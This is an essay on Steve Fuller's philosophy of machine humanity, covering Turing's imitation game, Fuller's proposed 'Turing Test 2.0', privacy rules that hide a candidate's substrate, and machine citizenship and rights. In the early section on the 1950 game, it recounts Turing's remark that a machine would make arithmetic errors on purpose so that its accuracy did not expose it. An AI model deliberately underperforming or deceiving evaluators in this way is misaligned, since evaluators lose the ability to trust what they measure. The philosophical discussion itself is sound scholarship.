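# Steve Fuller on artificial intelligence, the Turing test and passing as human

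## Turing's imitation game and Fuller's idea of the human

Steve Fuller is an American philosopher and sociologist who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at the University of Warwick. Social epistemology is the study of how societies organise the pursuit of knowledge and how they ought to. Fuller founded the field's journal in 1987. He also defends transhumanism, the movement to extend human capacities through science and technology. Virtual Futures' *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0* traces this interest to a European Union research project that ran from 2006 to 2009.

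Fuller's views on artificial intelligence follow from his claim that being human is a social and moral status, which a being acquires by meeting criteria. In his view, being born a member of Homo sapiens does not guarantee this status, and a machine might one day earn it. His prototype for a test of the criteria is the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, now better known as the Turing test.

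### The game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question of whether machines can think, but quickly replaced it with a game. He reasoned that if the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" settled the question, an opinion poll could answer it, which he considered absurd.

In Turing's imitation game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. A tries to make C get it wrong. If C asks about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. B tries to help C, and probably does best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since A can say the same. They answer by teleprinter so that C can't identify them by their voices.

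Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether C will now decide wrongly as often as before, so the test compares the machine's success at deceiving C with the man's. Later in the paper, Turing replaces the woman with a man, who plays B against the machine. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes tests that follow this simpler pattern, in which a judge types to a hidden person and a hidden machine side by side and tries to tell them apart.

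Typing also keeps physical traits out of the contest. Turing wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The interrogator can ask about anything that can be put into words, from a sonnet on the Forth Bridge to a chess problem. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine in the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

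Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of memory would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Warwick and Shah treat this as a pass mark, requiring the machine to mislead at least 30 per cent of its judges. They concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but defend using it because he gave figures nowhere else. Their standard still differs from the one Turing started with, because a machine could mislead 30 per cent of its judges and do much worse than a man playing the same role.

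Turing called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without fear of contradiction. He was interested in success at the game and was not troubled by failure, since he allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it played badly. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded that a machine write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing replied that anyone who applied this demand consistently could be sure of no mind except their own, and that people avoid the difficulty through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He granted that consciousness was mysterious but denied that the mystery had to be solved first.

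Warwick and Shah maintain that Turing never offered the game as an indication of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his paper, which uses the game to replace the question of whether machines can think. They are more convincing when they insist that deceiving someone for five minutes is a narrow achievement.

Turing did not ask whether a machine that played the imitation game well should have rights, owe duties or count as one of us. He came closest when he remarked that it would be harder for a person and a machine to be friends if the machine could not enjoy strawberries and cream. It is Fuller who moves from whether a machine can think to whether it has moral or legal status, and that step needs an argument that is not in Turing's paper.

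### *Humanity 2.0* and its critics

Fuller had developed some of these ideas in *Humanity 2.0* (2011), the first of three books on the human future that he published with Palgrave Macmillan between 2011 and 2014. In an article that forms the core of the book's third chapter, he argues that humanity is about to renegotiate its collective identity. His reasons are the spread of digital technology, the promises of biotechnology, growing ecological consciousness, and a sharper awareness of how much we share biologically with other animals. He adds that people have begun to extend their sympathy to animals and even androids at a time when health budgets are tight. He also argues that the computer changed the human condition more than any other innovation of the twentieth century.

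The philosopher Francis Remedios, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, focuses instead on Fuller's view of humanity as a project in which people organise themselves through Christianity, the university and the state to resist natural selection. The project draws on the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus, who held that human and divine qualities differ only in amount. Remedios calls the book a milestone in Fuller's work, but doubts that the public will accept genetic engineering as participation in the mind of God.

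Other reviewers were harsher. Times Higher Education's *Humanity 2.0* (2012) faulted Fuller for arguing from his own sympathy with intelligent design, the doctrine that living things show the work of a designer, and for giving little room to opposing considerations. New Humanist's *Humanity 2.0*, by a science journalist, complained that he glossed over the most interesting new research and returned to an old quarrel with Darwinists. Fuller had testified in 2005 for an American school district that wanted intelligent design taught, so the suspicion had some basis. But the complaints mostly concern his theology and his handling of science, and his argument about who counts as human does not depend on a designer.

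None of these reviewers mentions Turing, and neither does Fuller in his own summary of the book's argument. Three years later, in *Human Being=Homo Sapiens*, Fuller (2014) gave the name "Turing Test 2.0" to a test that would admit machines as human. He wrote the essay for Edge, a website that had asked its contributors which scientific idea was ready for retirement.

### Why "human" might not mean Homo sapiens

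Fuller wanted to retire the equation in his title. He observes that for most of the time since the invention of writing, most members of Homo sapiens have not qualified as human, and that race, class and gender still mark the gap between how people live and the ideal of full humanity. He sees much of social science, and the welfare state it helped justify, as an effort to close that gap.

Fuller's next premise is that evolutionists have seen only differences of degree between the powers of living things, and that few expect to find a stretch of DNA that makes us uniquely human. In his view, the special status of humans, the "naked ape", comes from the Abrahamic religions and has little support in science.

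The remaining premise concerns the word "humanity", which, according to Fuller's *Who are ‘You’ in the Future of Humanity?*, implied educability from its earliest use. Greeks and Romans associated it with how one carried oneself and Christians with how one behaved towards others, but both treated it as a condition that a person grows into. This is why universities teach the "humanities". Fuller traces the start of the modern habit of identifying humanity with a species to the mid-eighteenth century, when the naturalist Carl Linnaeus coined "Homo sapiens".

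Fuller concludes from this that belonging to Homo sapiens is perhaps neither sufficient nor necessary for being human. *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues, 2014) records his answers to students in Texas who had been reading the book. He describes the human as a standard that will always extend beyond those who currently meet it, and he expects animals and machines to meet it in time. He adds that this should not surprise anyone, given how long it took people to agree that all Homo sapiens count as human.

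The premises about biology and language give Fuller's argument modest support. He is right that if there is no sharp natural boundary around the human, we cannot use biology alone to decide where to draw a moral one. But differences of degree are as much a problem for a test as for a species boundary, because someone has to choose the pass mark. The older meaning of "humanity" also supports him less than it seems to, because the schools he has in mind took in children who already belonged to the species, and an infant has the capacity to learn before anyone teaches it.

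The history is a more serious problem, because it may count against Fuller's view. Masters who refused to treat slaves as human can naturally be described as mistaken about people who were human all along, in which case the remedy is to stop asking anyone to qualify. Fuller needs a different account of the wrong, and he can draw one from Mary Wollstonecraft. *The metaphysical standing of the human* (Fuller, 2019) cites her 1792 argument that women already met the standard by which men claimed civil rights and would help to raise it. On this account, the injustice lies in rigging the test, so the remedy is to make it fair.

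A fair test helps everyone who would pass it, but does nothing for a person with a severe cognitive disability who would fail. Fuller mentions such people only briefly in his Edge essay, writing that most of the species went unrecognised "not simply because they were too young or too disabled". The wording implies that youth and disability are the ordinary reasons for falling short. A rising standard makes the difficulty worse. In the exchange with the Texan students, Fuller himself says that a serious problem of transhumanism is that people have no reasonable way to opt out of an ever-escalating sense of what is normal.

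### The Universal Declaration as a hybrid

The main rival to Fuller's view is that a person holds rights simply by being a member of the human species. This view has circulated internationally since 1948, when the United Nations adopted it in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity* sets out at length Fuller's account of how this came about, which is the most developed part of his case.

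Fuller argues that most of what earlier revolutionaries called the rights of man were civil rights, meaning an individual's right to equal treatment within a self-governing community. People had to earn these rights by showing competence, traditionally by managing property well, which favoured those who inherited some. Modern states looked for other evidence of competence, such as literacy, so that inheritance would matter less. Civil rights belong to positive law, the law that a particular society makes for itself. Such societies treated their members as equals but were selective about whom they admitted, and Fuller compares them to gated communities.

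Natural law, the older tradition that derives duties from the nature of things, protected everyone, but according to their station. A serf could rightly revolt against an abusive master but not against a kind one. The Declaration kept natural law's universal reach without its hierarchy, and extended to everyone the equality that positive law had given only to citizens. Following the historian Samuel Moyn, Fuller credits this synthesis to the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain.

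Fuller admires the feat but thinks it unstable. Rights that people used to win by actual or potential achievement now rest on what he calls a heredity-based definition of humanity. The label is a little unfair, because all people share birth into the species. Unlike hereditary rank, it doesn't divide people from one another, and it works as a privilege only over outsiders such as animals and machines. Fuller also gives a good reason to keep the arrangement. He says the Declaration shifted the burden of proof onto those who regard other people's distress as a local concern that will take care of itself. Requiring people to earn human status would put that burden back on the person in distress.

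### Cishumanity, transhumanism and posthumanism

Fuller opposes what he calls cishumanity, the idea that one must be born a member of Homo sapiens to be human. He defines it this way in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist* and more briefly in the abstract of his chapter *Humanity's In-Betweenness* (2023). He credits the adjective "cishuman" to Georg Theiner, a philosopher at Villanova University, who coined it in conversation on the model of "cisgender", the term for people who identify with the sex of their birth. The parallel with gender is loose, since for Fuller the society a candidate wants to join sets the criteria for being human, and the candidate's own sense of being human would not settle the matter.

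The definition concerns what is necessary for being human, so one can reject cishumanity and still hold that everybody born to human parents is human without having to prove it. In the *Prolegomena*, Fuller discusses the Catholic philosopher Wennemann, who holds that membership of the species is sufficient for being human but not necessary. Fuller calls this a deft manoeuvre and raises no objection to it. On this view, a qualified machine could count as human without any person losing that status. Fuller asks for more for a political reason. He models human status on citizenship in a republic, where the native-born enjoy no privilege over those who earned their place. This is an argument about fairness to newcomers, and it cannot draw support from the history of exclusion.

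Fuller also distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists, though both look beyond the species. Transhumanists, in his usage, keep the human at the centre of value and seek to amplify what is distinctive and good in people, in silicon if necessary. Posthumanists remove the human from the centre and look for value in something wider, such as life or the capacity to suffer. Fuller points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a "posthuman" stage where Fuller would say "transhuman". In December 2013 Fuller attended a conference at Yale where, by his account, advocates of animal rights and of machine rights faced each other for arguably the first time. He classed the animal rights advocates with the posthumanists and the machine rights advocates with the transhumanists.

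Fuller sides with the transhumanists, and Turing's game suits their view because a machine does well in it by doing what people do. A posthumanist in the line of Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, would instead ask whether the machine can suffer. On that view, a machine that can suffer has a moral claim on us even if it can't hold a conversation.

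## How a machine would be judged human

Fuller describes Turing Test 2.0 in passages scattered over several essays, but they fit together into a procedure. A society decides what it requires of a human and commits to accepting any being that meets the requirement. The law stops the judges from finding out the candidate's substrate, meaning the material of its body. The judges assess how the candidate performs, and if it meets the requirement, the society admits it as human.

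The people among whom the candidate proposes to live set the criteria. Fuller takes the idea of a criterion from the Stoics, who believed that people have to make decisions in a world that doesn't settle matters for them. They must therefore set their own principles of judgement and abide by whatever follows. He adds, in the spirit of Kant, that someone with enough confidence in the principles may judge on behalf of all the beings they identify with, provided they will live with the consequences. Fuller suggests starting the list of criteria with a sympathetic look at the human traits that people have long seen in animals and machines, and that critics too easily dismiss as anthropomorphism.

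Without this commitment, a society could raise the standard each time a machine met it, much as people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once computers played it well. But Fuller also expects the standard of humanity to keep rising, and he does not say how long a society must keep it fixed for a candidate to have a fair chance.

### Selecting the computer in

Fuller describes the original Turing test as "selecting out" the computer from the human. His version would "select in" any computer or other being that passes. In a paper for *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (Michałowska, 2022), he calls his version a kind of citizenship test for "ontological aliens", beings of a different kind from us. He illustrates this with the film *Blade Runner*, in which police use an interview called the Voight-Kampff test to detect artificial people known as replicants. Fuller wants a world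 in which all the replicants would pass.

The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because Turing's game already gave a machine a way to succeed. Fuller departs further from Turing by replacing a contest between two players with a standard that a candidate can meet alone, and by making membership of a society depend on the result.

Fuller may also remove the machine's need to deceive, which is built into Turing's game. A society that cared about, say, sound judgement could admit a candidate that openly identified itself as a machine. Fuller is not consistent here, since he also writes that the point of the test is "to enable the replicants to pass as humans", which sounds like disguise. Open qualification fits his model of citizenship better, because naturalised citizens don't have to pretend that they grew up in the country. But if a candidate doesn't need to deceive, Fuller needs another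 reason to hide its origin from the judge, and he finds one in the judge's psychology.

### Narcissus as a judge

Fuller draws his account of the biased judge from Ovid's tale of Narcissus and Echo. Echo is a witty nymph whom a jealous goddess condemns to speak only by repeating the last words of others. She falls in love with Narcissus, who is frightened when she repeats his words. As a punishment, he falls in love with his own reflection. Fuller concludes that we should not reject qualities in others that we prize in ourselves merely because they did not come from us. He thinks those who do so confuse value with scarcity, as though human qualities would be worth less if more beings had them.

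Fuller thinks a narcissist could never administer the Turing test fairly. Such a judge would treat every similarity as a disguised difference that called for more questioning, and might think they could have programmed the candidate themselves. Fuller answers that the judge could have done so but did not. As an antidote, he recommends anthropomorphism, by which he means being ready to credit others with the qualities we most value in ourselves when they show signs of them.

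The myth fits this argument badly in one respect, because Narcissus hears only the ends of his own sentences, which is poor evidence that he has met another mind. Fuller mentions ELIZA, a 1960s program whose primitive algorithm was enough for people in need of counselling to treat it as human. A fair procedure has to guard against judges who are too generous as well as those who are too suspicious.

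Fuller pairs narcissism with what the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois called double consciousness, in which members of a subordinate group habitually see themselves as the dominant group sees them. Fuller argues that if they use that knowledge to meet the dominant group's standards, they may provoke revulsion instead of gaining acceptance. Du Bois, a Black scholar with a Harvard doctorate, aroused suspicion and even loathing in 1900s America, while white people were often more comfortable with Black people who fitted a servile stereotype. Fuller compares this with the "uncanny valley", the roboticists' term for the unease people feel at androids that are almost human. People may prefer a robot that looks mechanical for a similar reason.

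The comparison shows how a judge could hold success against a candidate, but not that the judge of a machine is making the same mistake. Du Bois's critics were judging a man whose abilities were beyond serious doubt, whereas the test is meant to find out what the android's abilities are. The uncanny valley also depends largely on looks and movement, which a judge can't see in a typed conversation.

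### Privacy 2.0

Fuller's remedy is a legal rule he calls Privacy 2.0. It would give judges access to a candidate's "track record" but not to its "material origin", to prevent them from cheating. He connects the rule with the idea of a legal person, which goes back to the *persona*, the mask an actor wore in ancient drama. A court looks at the mask, and only certain properties of the wearer are relevant to the case.

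Fuller does not object to governments and businesses mining data to predict who is likely to commit a crime. He objects when someone tells a suspect that the crime was in their nature, because this deprives the suspect of the chance to give another account of what they did. He thinks this is equally wrong whether the suspect is carbon-based or silicon-based.

But a candidate's track record is hard to separate from its origin. If the record shows that the candidate held ten thousand conversations at once, the judges will know it is a machine. Removing every such clue would also remove much of what the candidate has done. Fuller admits that the ideal becomes harder to maintain as the line between record and origin blurs, but he does not say where a court should draw that line.

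Concealment would not deal with every bias either. Ujhelyi, Almosdi and Fodor hypothesised in *Would You Pass the Turing Test?* that people may take a conversation partner for a machine because the partner expresses a view different from their own. Under Privacy 2.0, the judge would still see such views in the transcript.

An invented example shows how one might measure the bias that depends on knowing a candidate's origin. One hundred judges read the same transcript of a candidate's answers. The organisers tell 50 of them, chosen at random, that a machine wrote the answers, and tell the other 50 nothing. Of the uninformed judges, 35 (70 per cent) accept the candidate as human, compared with 20 (40 per cent) of the informed judges. The gap of 30 percentage points estimates the effect of the label. On Fuller's view this effect is substrate bias, in which judges deny a being, because of its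 material, a status that its performance would otherwise earn. The estimate is rough because the groups are small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 49 points. If the society had set its pass mark at 60 per cent, this candidate would pass under Privacy 2.0 and fail without it.

Calling the whole gap bias assumes that a candidate's origin is irrelevant to the judgment. Someone who thinks fluent answers are weaker evidence of a mind when a machine produces them would consider part of the gap justified.

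Fuller has himself judged one android, BINA48, under conditions very different from these. BINA48 is a head and shoulders mounted on a frame, and it speaks its answers to typed questions. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who campaigns for the rights of machines, has promoted it through her Terasem Movement, and her wife Bina was the model for it. BINA48 is meant to store what it learns and use it in increasingly creative ways until it develops its own style. Fuller found it "insightful albeit rambling" and compared it to a pub philosopher who has had slightly too much to drink. It had trouble telling when an answer was long enough, but was otherwise very fluent.

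Fuller presents BINA48 as a potential case of an android gaining a sense of self through long interaction with its creators, much as a child does with its parents, but he does not say that it passed. He knew what it was and whose wife it resembled, so he had the information that Privacy 2.0 would withhold. He also named no criteria in advance. His verdict is an impression of a conversation, and it gives little idea of what a formal judgement would look like.

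### Two paintings that look the same

In *Getting the Measure of Humanity*, Fuller uses the philosophy of art to argue that origin should not matter even to a judge who knows it. He starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's distinction between works of art that people can forge and those they cannot. A painting is a single finished object, so a copy can be a fake, but performers can complete a musical score in many ways, and none of their performances is a forgery of the others.

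Fuller contrasts this with a thought experiment from another philosopher, Arthur Danto. Two artists produce paintings that look the same to an observer, but one has used Rembrandt's method and the other Jackson Pollock's. Goodman might reply that a careful observer could always find some difference, and might then judge one painting inferior or even a forgery. On Fuller's account, Danto suspects that this judgement really comes from knowing that the paintings were made differently. For Danto, someone who likes one painting should like the other, and might even value the one made by Pollock's method more, since dripping paint was so unlikely to produce that result.

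For the human, the lesson would be that a machine that does what humans do is no more a forgery of a human than the Pollock is of the Rembrandt, because the machine has reached the same result in a different way. Danto's ideal viewer knows how both paintings came about and enjoys them all the more, so a society of such viewers would not need to hide anything. This suggests that the concealment in Privacy 2.0 is a precaution against judges who fall short of that ideal.

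Danto's work supports Fuller less than Fuller suggests. Danto's best-known argument concerns Andy Warhol's *Brillo Box*, which looked like an ordinary carton of scouring pads. He held that one of two indistinguishable objects can be art and the other not, because of the history and theory behind them. A critic of Fuller could say the same of two indistinguishable performances. The analogy is also weak because we can enjoy a painting for how it looks, but what we owe a being may depend on whether it has experiences, which its performance may not reveal.

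Fuller sees drawbacks in Danto's position. It relies more on the judge and makes the judgement more subjective, and many critics complained that Danto had dissolved the concept of art. Fuller asks whether an equally free conception of the human would do the same to humanity. He also questions whether such an open conception is sustainable in a world of finite resources, which he calls an empirically open question.

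He makes the doubt more concrete in his conference paper, where he writes that declaring humans, animals and machines equal is easy, but someone has to supply and pay for the energy they use. When two beings with different bodies compete for the same resources, a society must know how much of one's needs should count as equivalent to the other's. This is hard to reconcile with Privacy 2.0, because a judge who is not allowed to know what the candidate is made of cannot estimate what it would cost to sustain.

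### What Fuller leaves blank

Fuller leaves out most of the details needed to run Turing Test 2.0. He acknowledges "the issue of the number and nature of the questions" but addresses it only with a reference to *Blade Runner*. The film illustrates the problem well, since its examiner normally needs twenty or thirty questions to expose a replicant but takes more than a hundred with one who believes she is human. Yet it is an odd model for a test that ignores substrate, because the Voight-Kampff machine measures involuntary bodily reactions, such as widening pupils.

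*Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* recommends asking the machine about moral dilemmas, because they require no specialised knowledge. That would suit Fuller's interest in how a being behaves towards others, although a machine could learn good answers from what people have written about such dilemmas.

The length of the test is equally uncertain. Turing's prediction concerned five minutes of questioning. Fuller compares admitting new kinds of beings to enlarging the European Union, which monitors candidate states for political and economic stability before integrating them in stages. That suggests years of observation, and it's hard to see how anyone could keep what a candidate is made of secret for so long.

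He gives no pass mark either. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, by contrast, set a definite condition for a related test in *The Turing triage test* (2004). Sparrow proposes that a machine has moral standing comparable to ours when choosing between saving it and saving a human patient is the same kind of dilemma as choosing between two human patients. The condition is clear, though one may doubt that any machine will meet it. Sparrow's test also requires the judge to know which of the two is the machine, which is the opposite of what Fuller wants.

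Fuller would exclude narcissists from judging but offers no way to identify them. Helen Beetham, who writes about technology and education, points out that the test treats the mind of Turing's "average interrogator" as normal and never examines it, so the score hides the interrogator's culture and power. This is a serious worry for a test of citizenship. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The tests did not mention race, but the official chose the questions and marked the answers. Hiding the applicant's race would have helped, but a society could still choose criteria that it knew a particular group would fail.

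The philosopher of culture Aleksandra Łukaszewicz and the psychologist Paweł Fortuna took up Fuller's idea in a 2022 paper, *Towards Turing Test 2.0*. They summarise their study in the proceedings Michałowska edited. They presented 322 Polish citizens with six characters: a human, a cyborg, a robot in female form, a social robot, an animal and an algorithm. Respondents related each character to twelve attributes from positive psychology, such as curiosity, kindness and self-control. They also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which would be harder for them to hurt.

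The respondents gave every kind of character some moral status, to varying degrees. Fuller reports that the cyborg scored slightly below the human on both agency (the capacity to act) and experience (the capacity to feel). The cyborg was based on Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that turns light into sound.

The study supplies a possible list of criteria, which Fuller does not, but it leaves the other gaps unfilled. Respondents knew what each character was, so the study recorded their existing beliefs about kinds of beings and did not test how any candidate performs. Łukaszewicz and Fortuna treat the threshold for legal recognition as an open question, and they concede that such a test could make it possible to deny that some humans are persons.

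A newer survey suggests that a society could favour a different machine by changing which qualities it tested. Among the AIs in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, highest for mental agency, on a level with a chicken. A robot dog called Jennie rated highest for experience, though far below an ant. A self-driving Tesla rated highest for moral agency, about level with a chimpanzee.

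Łukaszewicz and Fuller also disagree about what passing the test should confer. She does not think the human should be the standard for personhood, and supports Harbisson's claim to a separate kind of personhood. Fuller, who doesn't claim to have settled the matter, wants to extend humanity itself. He observes that the law treats the individual human as the model of a person and defines the rights of animals and companies in relation to that model. He adds that if the test conferred personhood instead, non-human persons who had already passed should eventually be able to administer it.

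### Answers without understanding

The best-known objection to any test of this kind comes from the philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as the answers of a fluent speaker, though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by rule, can give the right answers without understanding them.

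Beetham thinks that Turing anticipated the point in an early paper in which someone plays chess against either a competent player or a written set of rules, and may find it hard to tell which. She imagines him replying "So what?" to Searle, since we can objectively know only the appearance of intelligence. Łupkowski (2024), in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, puts the Chinese room in a family of objections that he considers a straw man. The charge is convincing against objections that imagine a machine merely looking up a stored reply to everything. It is less convincing against Searle, because his conclusion covers any program, however it arrives at its answers.

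Fuller's account of criteria gives him a different defence. If being human is a status that a society confers, then a candidate that meets the society's criteria has that status, and no further fact about its inner life could show that the judges were wrong. A society that cared about understanding could make it one of the criteria, but would then face Searle's problem of how to test for understanding.

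This defence works only if inner life is irrelevant to the status, but the status is supposed to carry moral weight. *Moral zombies* describes creatures that act just as moral agents do but feel nothing, neither guilt at taking a life nor joy at saving one, and argues that algorithms resemble them and so are not moral agents. Fuller could appeal to Turing's polite convention about other minds, but we extend that convention to other people partly because they have bodies and brains like ours and grew up as we did. Privacy 2.0 hides this evidence from the judges. If very different inner workings can produce similar behaviour, knowing a candidate's origin is sometimes a reason for doubt and not just an occasion for prejudice. Fuller's supporters can fairly respond that anyone who insists on a human origin makes it impossible for a machine to pass, whatever it can do. Searle's objection is therefore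 a reason not to treat a pass as proof, but a society can still decide how much risk of error it will accept.

### Sorgner and the shifting goalpost

Stefan Sorgner, a transhumanist philosopher in Rome, doubts that suitable candidates will appear soon. In his book *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, he looks to gene technologies for the human future and, as Stamati notes in a review, plays down the idea of uploading minds to computers. Fuller accused the book of an "anti-silicon bias" and of cishumanity, since it allowed only members of Homo sapiens to become transhuman.

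Fuller mainly argued that Sorgner had committed himself to the current scientific consensus, although the line between the possible and the impossible has always shifted. Physicists such as Roger Penrose and Max Tegmark are already trying to change what counts as consciousness or life. Fuller also cited Francis Bacon's argument for experiments, which was that the normal course of events may give us too narrow an idea of what can happen.

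Sorgner replied in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture* that he had never called silicon-based persons impossible. He thinks they are scientifically unlikely in the near future, and says we cannot yet meaningfully call any digital entity alive. He agrees that science may change radically, but sees no way to guess how, and asks what he should rely on if not present knowledge. He also rejects the label "cishuman", because he left open whether our descendants would still belong to the human species. In another essay, Sorgner calls Fuller's approach anthropocentric and contrasts it with that of transhumanists who care about persons of any kind.

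Sorgner has the stronger argument about forecasting. We can't infer from scientists' past mistakes about limits which limits will be overcome, or when. But his doubts barely weaken Turing Test 2.0, which doesn't depend on when a machine qualifies. If none does for a century, the society that wrote the criteria has lost very little. His remark about life is a bigger problem for Fuller. A society might reasonably decide that only a living being can be human, and its judges could apply that criterion only by looking at what Privacy 2.0 forbids them to see.

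## What a machine that passes would gain and owe

A machine that passed Turing Test 2.0 would gain what Fuller calls human citizenship. He takes the idea from republics, whose citizens recognise one another as equals and have reciprocal rights and duties, and contrasts it with a status that a monarch grants as a favour. Saudi Arabia granted something like that favour in 2017, when it declared a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman dismisses the award as a gimmick in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020), since Sophia was essentially a chatbot with a face. Sophia was not a citizen in Fuller's terms either, because it had met no criteria and had no duties to other citizens.

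Fuller claims that the native-born enjoy no privilege in a republic, and supports this by citing the tradition that citizens' children validate their status through national service. But in the United States, the country he most admires for its openness to newcomers, immigrants take a test before they naturalise, while the Fourteenth Amendment has made birth on American soil a ground of citizenship since 1868. The republican model therefore supports testing newcomers better than it supports testing everyone.

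### From uplift to admission

Fuller's route to citizenship starts before the test, with what the science fiction writer David Brin called uplift. Under a "Welfare State 2.0", a society would prioritise research to raise promising animals and machines until they could live among humans as peers. Fuller regards compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination as early forms of uplift, which states offered only to humans within their borders. He concedes that one transhumanist's case for uplifting animals comes close to the classic liberal defence of imperialism and raises the question of consent.

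An invented case shows gaps in Fuller's route to human status. A freight company uses an AI agent to book ships and negotiate prices. The agent meets most of its republic's criteria for human status, but it abandons agreements whenever a better offer arrives. Under Welfare State 2.0, the republic would owe it help with this fault, presumably more training. Fuller does not say whether the company or the taxpayer would pay, or whether the agent could refuse. Refusal matters because training can change what an agent wants, including whether it still wants to be a citizen.

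Fuller models the next stage, a monitored period, on the enlargement of the European Union. The Union assumes that candidate countries can overcome their initial disadvantages, and it examines how they treat their own citizens. Integration then begins with free movement for students and workers, followed by common laws and transfers of revenue from established members. Fuller admits that both old and new members resist, but he wrote in 2014 that the process had worked so far. Britain voted to leave two years later. Fuller does not say whether a machine could likewise give up its citizenship, or whether the other citizens could expel it.

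For the freight agent, free movement would presumably mean the right to work for somebody else. The republic would have to end the company's ownership of the agent's software by this stage to make that possible, but Fuller gives no rule for doing so. In the dialogue that Brown and colleagues published, he advises anyone preparing for machines with rights to study how the law changed when former slaves and women gained the vote. The precedent is uncomfortable because when Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it compensated the owners and not the slaves. Yet without compensation, a company that stood to lose its agent would have good reason to make sure the agent failed the test.

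Liability raises a similar problem. If the agent signs a contract it cannot fulfil and a customer loses two million euros, the company pays as long as it owns the agent. After admission, the agent would have to pay from its own property, but Fuller does not say how it would acquire any, and he names no penalties. Chesterman points out that a fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to put economic gain first.

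Fuller comes closest to discussing these problems in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (Fuller, 2016). Morphological freedom is the right to be whatever one wishes, as long as others can too. Fuller contrasts it with John Locke's idea of the person as an individual who answers for his or her own decisions. Before Locke, as Fuller tells it, a noble and a serf who each committed murder were typically treated differently because of their rank. Locke's idea limits both credit and blame to what the individual did. Morphological freedom weakens this idea because it is more about being who you want to be now than about remaining yourself over time. Fuller thinks morphological freedom fits better with collective responsibility, in which the members of a group share liability for what the group is prone to do.

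If engineers retrain the freight agent a week after it signs the contract, a court following Locke needs to know whether the retrained agent is the one that signed. Fuller offers no way to tell. A collective rule would make every agent built on the same model liable for one agent's default. That is hard to reconcile with his objection, in the case for Privacy 2.0, to telling suspects that a crime was in their nature.

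Copies complicate voting as well. Fuller imagines a thousand simulated humans sharing one computer, at about the cost of one living person, and gradually acquiring versions of each other's memories. He is tempted to borrow a rule from the British music charts, which counted 100 streams of a song as one download. Beings who existed as streams from a computer would have to band together to be heard alongside people with bodies. At that rate, 10,000 copies of the freight agent would count as 100 embodied citizens, and a million copies would count as 10,000, so the rule would weaken the company's incentive to make copies without removing it. Fuller was writing about uploaded people, and he says the rule covers only a very simple and extreme case.

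Fuller also leaves open whether one machine passing the test would admit every copy of it. He compares admission both to a country joining the European Union, which makes all its citizens EU citizens without individual examination, and to immigration to a republic, where people apply one at a time. The first comparison implies that every copy would be admitted, and the second that each would have to pass separately.

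### Machine rights and animal rights

Fuller finds the case for machine rights more coherent than the usual case for animal rights because its advocates want machines to join human society. Animal advocates, he says, show that apes and dolphins can set and pursue long-term goals, but then ask only that humans leave them alone. He would expect them to call for uplift of such capable animals, or at least for translation devices. He calls their position a "separate but equal" policy, and doubts that its supporters are sincere in speaking of rights when the animals would owe nothing in return. *How Far Could Animal Rights Go Anyway?* (2016), a blogger's reply, accepts much of this criticism but not uplift as the remedy. Fuller's inference is also weaker than he suggests, since an ape with long-term goals might well prefer to live apart from humans.

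His main example is the American lawyer Steven Wise, who went to court in New York in December 2013 to win four captive chimpanzees a right to bodily liberty. Wise wanted to move them to a sanctuary. Fuller sides with lawyers who accused Wise of confusing rights with protection, which the law can also give to a heritage site. To explain the difference he turns to Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal theorist who broke the idea of a right into four elements:

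| Element | What its holder has | The freight agent as a citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Somebody else has a duty to the holder | A customer must pay it |
| Privilege | The holder has no duty to refrain from an act | It may leave its employer |
| Power | The holder can change legal relations | It can sign a contract |
| Immunity | Others cannot change the holder's legal position | Nobody can make it property again |

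Fuller argues that Wise asks for only one of Hohfeld's four elements of a right, immunity, and leaves out the elements through which a being asserts itself. But Fuller describes immunity as protection from having others alter one's constitution without consent, which blurs immunities with claims. A chimpanzee has an immunity if nobody may own it, and a claim if nobody may injure it. Wise himself presents the limited right as a first step toward broader rights, though Fuller doubts that most activists want to go further.

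Fuller connects this dispute to two theories of what rights are for. On the will theory, a right lets its holder enforce or waive another's duty. On the interest theory, a right protects something that matters to the holder's well-being, whether or not the holder can make such choices. Fuller favours the will theory, which he associates with a "right to be wrong". He thinks the interest theory treats the self like a plot of land and defines a being's interests by what has helped it to flourish in the past. In his view, a chimpanzee sanctuary does this when it treats the animals' comfort zone as their nature.

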